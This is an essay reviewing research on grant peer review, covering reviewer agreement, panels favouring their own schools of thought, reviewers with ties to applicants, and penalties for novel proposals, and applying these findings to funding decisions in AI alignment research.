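Medical researchers have been reviewing proposals for much longer, and they often agree no more than alignment researchers do. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed the same group of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. Individual reviewers were consistent with themselves. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the team was surprised that different reviewers gave quite different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

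The medical figures can be converted to make them comparable with TASTE. If two reviewers' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, they will put two random proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Carnes and Pier's slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) give an agreement coefficient of 0.084 for individual reviewers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Treated as a correlation, this gives two reviewers a 53% chance of agreeing on the order, the same as for the alignment researchers before discussion.

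Those reviewers then met in four panels. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, the panels' final scores did not vary less than the first ones. Scores within each panel moved closer together, with a coefficient of 0.67, but the panels agreed less with one another afterwards, at −0.05. If alignment researchers behave the same way, that would explain why overall agreement in TASTE did not rise even though discussion cleared up misreadings. Each pair may have corrected some errors but also settled on one partner's opinion. The panel results are also a reason to distrust any panel that cites its own consensus as proof of quality.

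Adding reviewers makes evaluations more reliable, but slowly. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching 0.5 took 12 reviewers. For a proposal's significance, the criterion nearest to research taste, it took between 17 and 21. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count past grants and papers. Forscher and colleagues point out that such counts can be reliable without being valid. Newcomers to alignment also have few grants or papers to count.

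Reviewers at some other funders agree more. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts on a European Union programme, even before they conferred. The NIH studies used only proposals that eventually won funding, and TASTE used proposals that had passed heavy filtering, so reviewers had few plainly bad proposals to agree about. Real alignment applications would include some, so agreement on them should be higher.

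How much that helps depends on which proposals reviewers agree about. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. Part of that gap is expected by chance, because when few applications clear the bar, even reviewers who guess will agree more often about those below it. Still, competitive funders make their hard choices near the top. Only eight of the 50 proposals in TASTE had scored 4 or 5, so its 77% mostly measures agreement about which ideas are passable and which are poor.

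Hesselberg and colleagues add that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch what the others miss. They traced only 3.1% of the disagreement to stable tendencies of particular reviewers. That doesn't rule out viewpoint bias, because a reviewer who is harsh on one school of thought and generous to another may look ordinary on average.

### Rating arguments instead of proposals

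Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) got closer agreement by asking raters a narrower question in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short position texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects that nobody can settle by experiment. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on measures including how central the point it attacked was to the position, how successfully it attacked that point, and whether its claims were correct. They did not have to say whether the position itself was true.

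In a test on 52 critiques, six people first rated the critiques separately, though two rated only part of the set. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their first ratings differed from the group's final average by about 0.08 to 0.13, and their last ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

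This is encouraging, but the group checked its consensus only against itself, and Pier and colleagues found that agreement within a panel didn't carry over to other panels. Many of the critiques were also plainly weak. When a critique appealed to intuition, the raters' own intuitions affected the score, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions often correlate with their conclusions. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, though they accept that other raters might have given different results.

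A proposal is harder to rate than a critique because its value depends on how future AI systems behave, which alignment researchers dispute. But raters can ask narrower questions about part of a proposal. For example, two people who disagree about whether models will learn to deceive their overseers can still ask whether a given experiment would detect the deception if it occurred.

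## How review panels favour their own schools of thought

Scores alone can't show whether a reviewer marked a proposal down because it came from a rival school of thought, so researchers have to listen to reviewers argue. The sociologists G. D. L. Travis and Harry Collins did this at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council, which awarded public grants for university science, and described its committees in *New Light on Old Boys* (1991).

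### Friends and schools of thought

Critics of grant review had mostly complained about "old boyism", meaning that reviewers favour friends, former students and people from the same few universities. Travis and Collins replied that this would have little effect on the overall direction of science. They thought cognitive particularism mattered more. This is reviewers' tendency to favour work from their own school of thought, whether or not they know the applicant.

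A committee that favours its own school of thought can narrow the research it funds in a way that favouring its own university may not. Suppose two universities each employ ten experimentalists and ten theorists, all equally able, and a committee has ten grants to give. If it gives eight to the university where its members work, researchers at the other one lose out unfairly, but experimentalists and theorists still get about five grants each. If it gives eight to experimentalists, one approach to the science gets four-fifths of the money.

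The argument is weaker when friends also share ideas. For example, an alignment mentor who does a former fellow a favour probably helps the mentor's own agenda too.

Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, point out that a 1978 study of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) by Stephen Cole and colleagues had already listed a shared view of the field as one possible source of favouritism, alongside friendship and rank. But friendship and rank are easier to count. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, describe a literature that compared award decisions with applicants' age, race, gender and prestige, and mostly concluded that reviewers were fair. Even if that conclusion is right about cronyism, it doesn't show whether reviewers favour their own schools of thought. Mitroff and Chubin, in *Peer Review at the NSF* (1979), object that Cole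 had no data, from interviews for example, on how far favouritism affects a reviewer's idea of quality.

### What watching a committee can prove

Travis and Collins illustrated cognitive particularism with their observations of the committees. An observer hears the reasons that members give one another, and can notice when "this is important" amounts to "this is what my colleagues and I do". One clear case is enough to show that cognitive particularism occurs.

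Observing panels isn't enough to show how often reviewers favour their own school of thought or whether this changes who gets funded. A committee normally judges a set of proposals once, so nobody sees how a committee from another school would have judged them. An observer also can't easily tell bias from good judgment, because a reviewer may use the same words to back a weak proposal from their own school as a strong one. Members may also be careful about what they say. One panel chair told Lamont and colleagues that the biases people bring to meetings tend to be well camouflaged.

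Pier and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having four panels score the same applications. To test for cognitive particularism, they would also have had to fill the panels from different schools of thought. Statistical studies of reviewers who work close to an applicant's subject come closer to this test, although they don't observe the reviewers' discussions.

### Twelve panels in the humanities and social sciences

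The sociologist Michèle Lamont and her co-authors gathered the kind of evidence needed to address Mitroff and Chubin's complaint. They studied twelve panels in five American fellowship competitions and held 81 interviews, 66 of them with 49 panellists and the rest with panel chairs and the programme officers running the competitions. Interviews lasted about 90 minutes and usually took place within days of the meeting. The researchers asked each panellist which proposals they had liked and disliked, and how the group had settled the contested ones. They also sat in on three panels.

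An anthropologist on one of the panels said that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". In an excerpt from her 2009 book *How Professors Think*, published by HuffPost as *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, Lamont writes that evaluators are generally senior and established, and often define excellence as whatever appeals to them most, which tends to be whatever is most like them. People who work in a dominant paradigm may then get more than their share. Lamont and colleagues also report that panellists tended to find in proposals the same types of originality that they saw in their own work.

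But Lamont also describes the same evaluators as firmly committed to rewarding the strongest proposal and proud of their ability to set aside their own interests. The bias she describes therefore works through sincere judgments, at several points in the process.

### How the effect arises

This bias can start with the choice of reviewers. The programme officers in Lamont's study chose them carefully, and one programme almost always excluded people from universities such as Harvard, Yale and Princeton, which act as gatekeepers. A chair recalled with some pride that a panel had firmly rejected a student whom the funding agency's president called his best in 25 years. Such practices protect well against old boyism but much less against cognitive particularism, because a panel without anyone from Harvard can still consist entirely of people who think alike.

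Each reviewer then has to decide whether the proposal's question matters. A political scientist on one panel thought experts could judge a research design, but he didn't consider the choice of topic objective. Panellists were candid about their tastes in topics. One who backed a proposal on sports mentioned that she had been an elite tennis player at school, and another, who had just come back from watching songbirds, liked a proposal about them. Such tastes are probably harmless because they differ from person to person and should mostly cancel out, but a taste shared by a whole school won't. Li (2013) quotes a reviewer of medical grants to the effect that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Elite employers face a similar difficulty when they hire for "fit".

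A short proposal always leaves something out, and the reviewer has to decide whether the gap is a detail or a fatal flaw. One historian said he had to explain a research strategy to his panel because the applicant hadn't spelled it out, though other historians would have found it obvious. Without a historian there, the panel might well have counted the gap against the applicant.

A geography proposal led to an open quarrel of this sort. The applicant wrote that she would "measure" a change, and an economist objected that she had no method for doing so. He called the proposal great in spirit and bad in execution, and said he was only holding her to her own standard. A historian took "measure" to mean a qualitative assessment and thought the economist was imposing his own discipline's idea of measurement. They had seven minutes. The panel funded the proposal, which the historian attributed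 to his having thrown a fit and to his argument that a yes was better than a longer fight about method. It's hard to say who was right. The economist may have found a real flaw, but each of them read an ambiguous word the way their own training suggested. Mahoney's reviewers did something similar when, working alone, they looked harder at unwelcome results.

Finally, panels defer to the member whose expertise is closest to the subject. One panellist wanted to contest a Russia specialist's comments on some proposals, but gave way when the specialist told her that there were already eleven books in Russian on one topic. That was a sensible reason, but outsiders can't easily tell a specialist's knowledge from their preferences. Lamont and colleagues found that panellists also treated open doubts about an expert's judgment as a breach of custom. The only historian on one panel felt almost uncomfortable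 with how much weight his opinions carried.

Deference can multiply the effect of one person's bias. Suppose a panel of five scores a proposal, and one member marks it down by 1.5 points because it comes from a rival school. If the others score independently, the average falls by 0.3. If they all copy the biased member's score because that member's expertise is closest to the proposal, the average falls by 1.5.

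Suppose a fellowship programme choosing between the two applicants from earlier recruits five panellists who have supervised fellows before. Four run experiments, and the fifth did theory for some years but gave it up after deciding that it couldn't help in time. A's project on hidden behaviour in a small model resembles the four's own work, so they easily see why it matters. A hasn't explained how to check that the planted behaviour survives further training, but one panellist knows a standard way to do this and assumes A does too. B hasn't said which real systems would satisfy the premises of the proof, and nobody volunteers an answer, so the gap looks fatal. The four then ask the fifth, as the nearest expert, who says that B's direction is unpromising. They defer and give the place to A, although no panellist has met either applicant or said anything they don't believe.

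### Customs that hold panels back

Panellists in Lamont's study also restrained themselves, sometimes to the disadvantage of their own field. Many said they judged proposals from other disciplines less harshly because they couldn't see the weaknesses. An English professor gave high marks to proposals that sounded exciting, then heard from another panellist that the work wasn't original. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists he had on a panel, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

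This is some of the best evidence against the idea that reviewers simply favour their own kind. But it concerns disciplines and regions, and a specialist can be hard on a field as a whole while being lenient towards one school within it. If Middle East specialists turned down proposals mainly from approaches they disliked, the chair would have noticed the same pattern. We can't tell from the interviews whether they did.

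Panellists also seem to be more generous to other fields when their own is secure. A historian told the researchers that he was sometimes a little harder on history, and that since history does very well, this was "a luxury I can afford". Other panellists described two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy win something, and philosophy proposals tend to get few awards. If the same holds in alignment, researchers with a well-funded agenda would be the most likely to judge other agendas fairly, and the few theorists on a panel would be the most likely to look partisan, even if their judgment is no worse.

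Some panellists declared their biases. One suspected that he was scoring anthropology and history proposals too low, checked his scores before the meeting, confirmed his suspicion, and told the others. This took little effort and let the panel correct for his bias, but it only worked because he could sort the proposals by discipline.

### Judging work by its own discipline's standards

Mallard and colleagues use the same interviews to argue that panels often overcome these differences. They sorted panellists' remarks about theory and method into four "epistemological styles", or ideas of what makes research good. A panellist could use more than one.

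| Style | What panellists who used it praised | Share of the 49 panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Close attention to a complicated case, for scholarly reasons | 78% |
| Positivist | Tests of rival hypotheses that lead to general theories | 29% |
| Constructivist | Close attention to a case, by a researcher who reflects on how their own identity and politics shape the work | 22% |
| Utilitarian | Tests of hypotheses that bear on real-world problems | 10% |

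Panels mostly didn't split, even though more than half of the social scientists used the positivist style and none of the humanists did. Panellists told the interviewers that a fair reviewer uses the standards of the applicant's own field, a practice Mallard and colleagues call "cognitive contextualization". For example, an anthropologist gave a political scientist's proposal a high mark for its amount of fieldwork, though she would have marked an anthropologist down for doing the same amount.

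The researchers found only three serious disputes in the twelve panels, and in each, panellists accused somebody of imposing the wrong standard. In one, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance literature. He tried to persuade them by praising the applicant's eye for complexity, a quality that most panels valued. The literary scholar found the proposal's universal claims intellectually flawed and, according to the theorist, also admitted to being usually prejudiced against political theory. The programme officer had to call a vote, which was very unusual. The theorist ate lunch alone, convinced that the panel was wrong, and the officer spent the break persuading him that he could still expect a fair hearing on the remaining proposals.

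Mallard and colleagues take the anger in these cases as evidence that panellists do hold to the rule, since people don't get so upset over a rule they don't recognise. This is persuasive evidence that the rule exists, but it is less clear whether panellists follow it when nobody objects. In describing the meetings, 31 of the 49 panellists used only one style, and the researchers explain that many preferred to stay silent rather than judge work by standards they didn't share. A positivist political scientist said he tends to shut up when history proposals come up. This kept him from marking historians down unfairly, but it also left the decision to the historians in the room.

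The interviews also mostly cover whether panellists thought their own panels were fair. Almost all of them did, and they also thought their panels had found the best proposals. Rejected applicants might have answered differently. Lamont writes that nobody can reach a definite, evidence-based conclusion about whether the system as a whole is fair.

### Whether alignment has disciplines to defer to

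Judging a proposal by its own field's standards works best when the field agrees on them. *Peering behind the curtain of peer review* (Berkowitz, 2009), an interview with Lamont, reports that history and economics do well on mixed panels partly because their members agree about which projects deserve money, while English, anthropology and political science do worse because their members disagree about what excellence is.

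Alignment looks more like political science. Researchers in interpretability and evaluations share some practices, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, and a reviewer from another area could learn to apply them. But the raters in TASTE all did empirical safety work, and when working alone they agreed little more often than chance. Agent foundations can use the standard from mathematics for whether a proof is valid, but it has no agreed standard for whether the premises are worth proving anything about, which is most of what a judge of research taste would want to know.

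A fellowship panel can give awards to a historian and an economist without deciding whether history is worth doing. An alignment grantmaker usually wants to reduce a particular danger, and so has to ask whether theory, or interpretability, will help. The grantmaker could judge a theorist's skill by theorists' standards, but their own worldview would still influence whether they fund theory at all.

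Lamont and colleagues did not claim that their findings hold for panels within a single discipline. They had permission to study such panels at the NSF until the agency's lawyers refused access on privacy grounds. They suggest that members of such panels might defer to experts on each subfield, especially in fields with little consensus, or might compete for the right to speak on a topic. The philosophy quarrel is a small example of this competition. One opponent said that she always defers to people with expertise in a field, but thought that this proposal had entered her own field. Alignment researchers with firm views on how hard alignment is could say the same about nearly any agenda, because every agenda depends on some answer to that question.

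## Whether close reviewers know more or favour their own

A panel usually has good reason to defer to the member whose work is closest to a proposal. That member knows which methods tend to fail and what other people have already tried, and can probably tell strong work from weak more accurately than someone whose expertise is further from the subject. But they have also spent years in the area and may want it to grow. A funder who relies on close reviewers therefore takes on their preferences, but excluding them would mean losing their knowledge.

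*Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) found that researchers with a connection to a panel member were more likely to win money from China's National Natural Science Foundation. The panel members may have known that these researchers were good, or they may have been helping people they liked. The success rate of connected applicants can't show which of these matters more.

The economist Danielle Li separated the two explanations by comparing strong applicants with weak ones. Suppose a distant reviewer can barely tell two proposals apart and gives the weak one 5 out of 10 and the strong one 6. An unbiased expert might give them 3 and 8. An expert who adds a point to everything in their own area would give them 4 and 9. Expertise therefore raises strong applicants' scores and lowers weak applicants' scores, while bias raises both.

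### Li's method

Li (2017), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studies reviewers at the NIH, as Pier and colleagues did. Li starts from a model in which a reviewer advises a committee. The reviewer judges applications from their own area more precisely, but also gets a private benefit from seeing them funded, whatever their merit, and so will recommend some that fall slightly short of the bar. If the bias is small, the committee should still follow the advice. If the bias is large enough, the recommendations become so uninformative that the committee should reject everything from the reviewer's area, because the average application isn't worth funding.

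Leaving out the control variables, the equation that Li estimates is:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × closeness × quality

A positive c means that applicants with close reviewers do better at every level of quality, which Li interprets as bias. A positive d means that committees respond more strongly to differences in quality when the applicant has a close reviewer, which she interprets as expertise.

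Li also has to account for how selective a committee is, because unbiased experts can raise an area's success rate too. Suppose the average application deserves a 5 and the funding bar is 7. A distant reviewer's impressions may be so vague that the committee never rates any application above 6, so it funds nobody. An expert's opinion might raise the rating to 8 or 9 for a few applications, which then get funded.

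### Close reviewers and rejected applicants

Li's 2013 draft linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them, and the published estimates use 93,558. The applications were for R01s, the grants that support most academic biomedical laboratories in the United States. Li describes a typical committee as having 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. All of them voted, and the NIH funded applications in order of score until the money ran out.

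Li counted a reviewer as close if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so they will have more close reviewers. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those were permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary members, although their own records are similar. Applicants with one permanent close reviewer produced work of similar quality to those with one temporary close reviewer, averaging 11.4 and 10.3 citations on Li's measure, a gap that could be due to chance. If the applicants with a permanent close reviewer did better in review, that reviewer's influence was probably the reason.

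The applicants whom the NIH rejected were harder to judge. R01 committees expect so much preliminary evidence that researchers often apply when the work is nearly finished, and then publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore counted citations to papers that the applicant had published within a year of the meeting and that shared at least four meaningful words with the application's title. The money had little time to affect work published so soon. Among applications with similar scores, the funded ones did no better on this measure than the rejected ones, and the results were nearly identical when Li used papers from the year before the meeting.

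This matching rule misses many relevant papers. In 1999 John Boothroyd of Stanford applied for a grant to study how the parasite *Toxoplasma* enters and leaves cells. Li lists five papers under his name from the following months, and her rule matched only one of them, although three acknowledged the grant. About 86% of all applications have no matched citations. Some of those proposals were presumably poor, but others may have led to papers two years later, or to papers with differently worded titles. The results held up when Li loosened the matching rule or extended the window to five years.

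### How large the effects were

About 21% of applications scored well enough for funding. Each permanent reviewer who had cited the applicant raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The increase was almost as large for applications with no matched citations, so Li attributes it to bias.

She found expertise as well. An increase of one standard deviation in an application's quality, or 51 citations, raised its chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points if a permanent reviewer had cited the applicant, compared with 0.7 points if a temporary reviewer had. Committees were thus about twice as sensitive to quality in the areas that their influential members knew.

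A simpler comparison shows the same pattern. With an additional close permanent reviewer, applications that led to no cited paper gained 0.4 points, those that led to at least one gained 1.3, and those that led to some of the most cited papers of their field and year gained 2.1. Among applications for projects new to the NIH, the strongest quarter gained 1.9 points. The weakest quarter lost 0.8 points, which bias alone would not explain, though the loss was only marginally significant.

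In her other test, Li compared the same applicant at different meetings, where different numbers of reviewers had cited the applicant. An additional close reviewer added 0.6 points on average. The gain was 0.4 points for the weakest quarter of applications, 1.1 for the third quarter and 0.9 for the strongest. Like the main result, this shows that closeness helps, but the gain doesn't grow steadily with quality, so the evidence for expertise is weaker here.

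To find the net effect, Li simulated what the NIH would have funded if committees had treated applicants with close permanent reviewers like everyone else. About 2,500 applications, or 2.7%, would have switched between funded and unfunded. The funded work would have earned 3.1% fewer citations and produced 2.7% fewer papers. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, which seems about right. A 3% loss on a rough measure is a good reason not to ban close reviewers, though their bias is still a concern.

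The simulation also removes both the expertise and the bias. A funder who could keep the expertise and remove only the bias would do better than either the real NIH or the simulated one. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li put this wish as "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest", and called it a much harder problem.

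Her figures also leave out people who never apply. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an article on an early version of the research, Li points out that a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. That lost effort would not show up in the citation counts.

Closeness can also work against applicants, because reviewers may see them as rivals. Boudreau and colleagues assigned medical proposals to reviewers at random and found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise.

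### Spanish promotions and an economics journal

Spain's centralised promotion exams for academics provide a cleaner test of connections because they assigned evaluators to committees at random. Candidates who were assigned an evaluator they knew should therefore have otherwise resembled those who weren't. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) found that candidates were significantly more likely to be promoted if they knew an evaluator.

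The advantage was larger when the candidate and evaluator knew each other better. In an earlier version of the study, Zinovyeva and Bagues estimated that having a co-author or PhD adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. If output follows a bell curve, that would lift an average candidate above about five-sixths of the field. Weaker ties, such as the evaluator having sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped a quarter as much.

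Zinovyeva and Bagues report that promoted candidates with a weak link to an evaluator became more productive than other promoted candidates, which suggests that the evaluators knew something useful that the formal record didn't show. Promoted candidates with a strong link had significantly worse research records both before and after promotion. In the published version of their paper, bias outweighed information when the evaluator was the candidate's adviser, colleague or co-author.

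The most likely explanation is that, as ties get closer, knowledge levels off while loyalty keeps growing. Someone who sat on a thesis committee has read the thesis and heard its author defend it, which is enough to learn a good deal about the author's ability. An adviser may know more, but much of it is already visible in the student's papers. The adviser also has much more at stake, because a student's promotion brings the adviser credit, rewards years of shared work and may strengthen the adviser's department. Li's reviewers had usually read an applicant's papers but had not necessarily worked with the applicant, so her findings fit the Spanish result for weak links.

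The Spanish results don't show whether the strong ties were personal, intellectual or both. A professor who promoted a former student may have been helping a friend or supporting a school of thought, and the student's productivity record would look the same either way.

Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2024), in *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, studied submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, where editors reject some papers without sending them to reviewers. Authors were more likely to get past this stage if they had attended the same PhD programme as the editor, had worked with the editor, belonged to the same National Bureau of Economic Research programme, or were close to the editor in the co-author network. Reviewers were also more favourable to authors who shared their PhD programme or a past employer. Papers were not assigned to editors and reviewers at random, so the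 researchers used statistical controls to allow for how they were matched.

An earlier version of the paper by Carrell and colleagues reports "some evidence" that published papers by better-connected authors went on to receive fewer citations. This suggests that editors accepted weaker work from people they were close to, as the Spanish committees seem to have done. If editors had used their connections mainly to spot hidden quality, these papers should have received at least as many citations as others. The inference is uncertain, though, because one group's papers can average fewer citations even when editors apply the same minimum standard to every group.

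Carrell and colleagues also found that shared signs of ability, such as having published in the top five economics journals or working in a similarly ranked department, affected decisions. This preference is hard to classify because a degree from a strong programme is some evidence of ability, but an editor who holds one may overrate it.

### When a biased expert beats a neutral outsider

A numerical example shows how much bias a funder should tolerate. Suppose one of the two fellowship applicants from earlier has a project that deserves a point more than the other's, and each is equally likely to have the better one. A reviewer who works on A's subject estimates the gap between the projects with a typical error of 1 point but adds a bonus to A. A neutral reviewer from another field adds no bonus but has a typical error of 2 points. Both reviewers' errors follow a bell curve.

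The neutral reviewer picks the better project with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With a bonus of β points, the close reviewer is right with probability Φ(1 + β) when A is better and Φ(1 − β) when B is. The results are:

| Reviewer | Right when A is better | Right when B is better | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral outsider | 69% | 69% | 69% |
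| Close, no bonus | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Close, bonus of 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Close, bonus of 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Close, bonus of 1.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Close, bonus of 2 | 100% | 16% | 58% |

The funder makes fewer mistakes with the biased expert than with the outsider only if the bonus is below about 1.27 points. But B is worse off with the expert once the bonus reaches 0.5. With a bonus of 1, the expert is right more often than the outsider overall, yet picks B only half the time when B is the better candidate. A funder who looked only at the overall success rate would miss this, which could matter a great deal if few others are trying B's approach.

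The answer also depends on how many reviewers the funder can recruit. Suppose the bonus is 1 point and the funder averages the estimates of four reviewers whose errors are independent. Four close reviewers who all share the bias are right 75% of the time, barely more often than one close reviewer, while four neutral outsiders are right 84% of the time. Close reviewers are therefore most useful when the funder can recruit only one or two people.

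### Stakes and missing outcomes in alignment

The NIH had about 180 standing committees and a large profession to fill them from, so it could often find a reviewer who knew an applicant's work but not the applicant. Alignment is a far smaller field. One respondent to CaML's poll complained that hardly anyone works on agent foundations, and those few are probably the only people who could judge B's proof. Many of them will have supervised B, worked with B, or applied for the same grants. Their ties to applicants look more like a Spanish PhD adviser's than like those of Li's reviewers, and Zinovyeva and Bagues found that advisers' bias outweighed their better knowledge of the candidates.

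Li's estimate also doesn't measure viewpoint bias, because she measured closeness by subject, and a reviewer can cite a paper in order to attack it. Hubinger or Garriga-Alonso, for example, could be close to an applicant's subject but oppose their worldview. Li's 0.7 points would mix such critics with allies. If critics mark down what allies mark up, the effect of sharing a worldview could be larger than 0.7 points.

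Close reviewers' expertise may also be worth less in alignment than in biomedicine. Biomedical reviewers have watched many projects in their area succeed or fail. A close reviewer in alignment can tell whether an experiment would detect what it is meant to, and whether somebody has already run it, which some of the raters in TASTE didn't know. Neither skill helps much in predicting whether the agenda will help with future systems, so a specialist may have only a little more insight there than a careful outsider. If the close reviewer's typical error in the example is 1.9 points instead of 1, a bonus of only 0.6 makes the neutral outsider the better judge.

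The strongest argument for close reviewers is that Li could check their judgments against later results. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a related study in which Li and Agha counted the publications, citations and patents that followed from NIH grants. An alignment funder could also count citations, but they come from the same field whose judgment is in doubt. Suppose interpretability and theory projects are equally valuable, but interpretability papers get twice as many citations because more people work on the subject. If a reviewer always preferred interpretability, Li's method would count part of that preference as good judgment.

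Funders can still reduce the problem where ties are closest. Advisers and recent co-authors should probably not score an applicant, although they can answer factual questions about the applicant's work. Someone who has only read that work is a better judge. Funders should be more careful with first-time applicants, because Li's estimates for researchers with no previous NIH funding were too imprecise to tell whether close reviewers helped. She suggests that a reviewer who cites a newcomer's paper often knows the senior scientist behind it rather than the newcomer. The same is likely true of a fellow whose only paper came out of a mentor's project.

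An alignment funder could also keep individual reviewers' scores, which the NIH destroyed after each meeting. With those scores, the reviewers' declared views and some follow-up on rejected applicants, it could begin to check whether its reviewers favour their own side. But it could detect only a large bias. At the NIH's success rate, reliably detecting a difference of 0.7 percentage points takes about 50,000 applications in each group. With 1,000 in each group, the funder could reliably detect only a difference of 5 points or more.

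## How evaluators treat novel and unfamiliar proposals

Li's reviewers knew whose application they were reading and could argue for it in committee. In the grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), evaluators didn't see applicants' names or discuss the proposals. They gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. They also seemed to mark down very novel proposals, though the evidence for that is weaker.

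The competition, at a research-intensive American medical school, asked for ideas about a disease of the hormone system. Applicants worked alone and each submitted a research hypothesis of about six pages. The best 12 each won $2,500, and their ideas formed the basis of a later call for proposals for $1 million in seed grants. The competition suits the study of research taste because evaluators had little to judge beyond the choice of problem and approach.

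### How the experiment worked

The university's president invited proposals by email, and 150 came in. Boudreau and colleagues then asked 180 members of the medical faculty to evaluate them, and 142 agreed. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no link to it. They averaged 101 publications, about ten times as many as the applicants.

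Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs and about 14 scores per proposal. Evaluators didn't know the applicants' names or one another's. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research.

Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between evaluators and proposals using the 26,579 standard subject terms that American medical librarians use to index papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 terms. The researchers treated these terms and the terms on the evaluator's own papers as two vectors, took the angle between them, and ranked all the pairings from closest to most distant.

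The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its term pairs that had never appeared together in any of about 21 million earlier articles. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so it would score about 20% if 13 of them were new. The researchers also ranked the proposals by this score.

A proposal's novelty and its distance from the evaluator's expertise do not always increase together. A routine study of thyroid hormones is far from a brain surgeon's expertise but not novel. If an endocrinologist proposes linking the thyroid to something nobody has studied alongside it, the proposal is novel but still close to the expertise of other endocrinologists.

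### How large the effects were

| Comparison in the 2016 article | Difference in score, out of 10 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who hasn't published on the disease, against one who has | +0.37 | 0.10 |
| Most distant evaluator, against the closest | +0.86 | 0.33 |
| Most novel proposal, against the least novel, with controls | −2.67 | 0.64 |
| Most novel proposal, against the least novel, without controls | −0.25 | 0.20 |

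The distance result is strong. Evaluators received their proposals at random, so the researchers could compare scores for the same proposal and adjust for each evaluator's general leniency. Scores rose steadily with distance, and the gap of 0.86 points is about half a standard deviation of the scores after average differences between proposals and between evaluators are removed.

The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so they had to control for other differences between proposals, including topic, length, number of references and the applicant's publications. They had this information for only 689 evaluator-proposal pairings, all for applicants from the host university. With 14 evaluators per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals. Novelty varies only between proposals, so extra evaluators add less evidence about its effect than extra proposals would, and the standard error probably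 understates the uncertainty.

The estimate also depends heavily on the controls. Without them, novel and ordinary proposals scored nearly the same. Boudreau and colleagues point out that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, which they take as a sign that no hidden flaw in the novel proposals explains it. That argument is fair, but it means the penalty is a gap between the scores novel proposals got and the scores a statistical model predicts from the controls. The penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

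An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), gives different figures from the same competition. Its analysis used the raw share of unseen pairs, which ranged from 0 to 0.47, and all 2,130 pairings, with fewer controls. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, which would drop it about 7 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. On the 2016 scale, the penalty for one standard deviation of novelty is about 0.8 points with controls and less than 0.1 without. The penalty may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

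In the working paper, evaluators also rated each proposal's feasibility separately, and controlling for those ratings removed 23% of the penalty. Doubts about whether a project could be done therefore don't explain most of it. The penalty remained even though evaluators knew that the organisers had encouraged "out of the box" proposals, so a funder's announcement that it welcomes new ideas may not lead its reviewers to reward them.

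### Seeing more flaws near home

Boudreau and colleagues think the limits of expert thinking explain both results. Specialists notice more about a proposal than outsiders do, and most of the extra things they notice are flaws, because an idea's promise is usually easier to see than its problems. For example, if a proposal has ten strengths and ten weaknesses, an outsider might spot eight strengths and three weaknesses, while a specialist might spot all ten strengths and eight weaknesses and therefore have a lower opinion of it.

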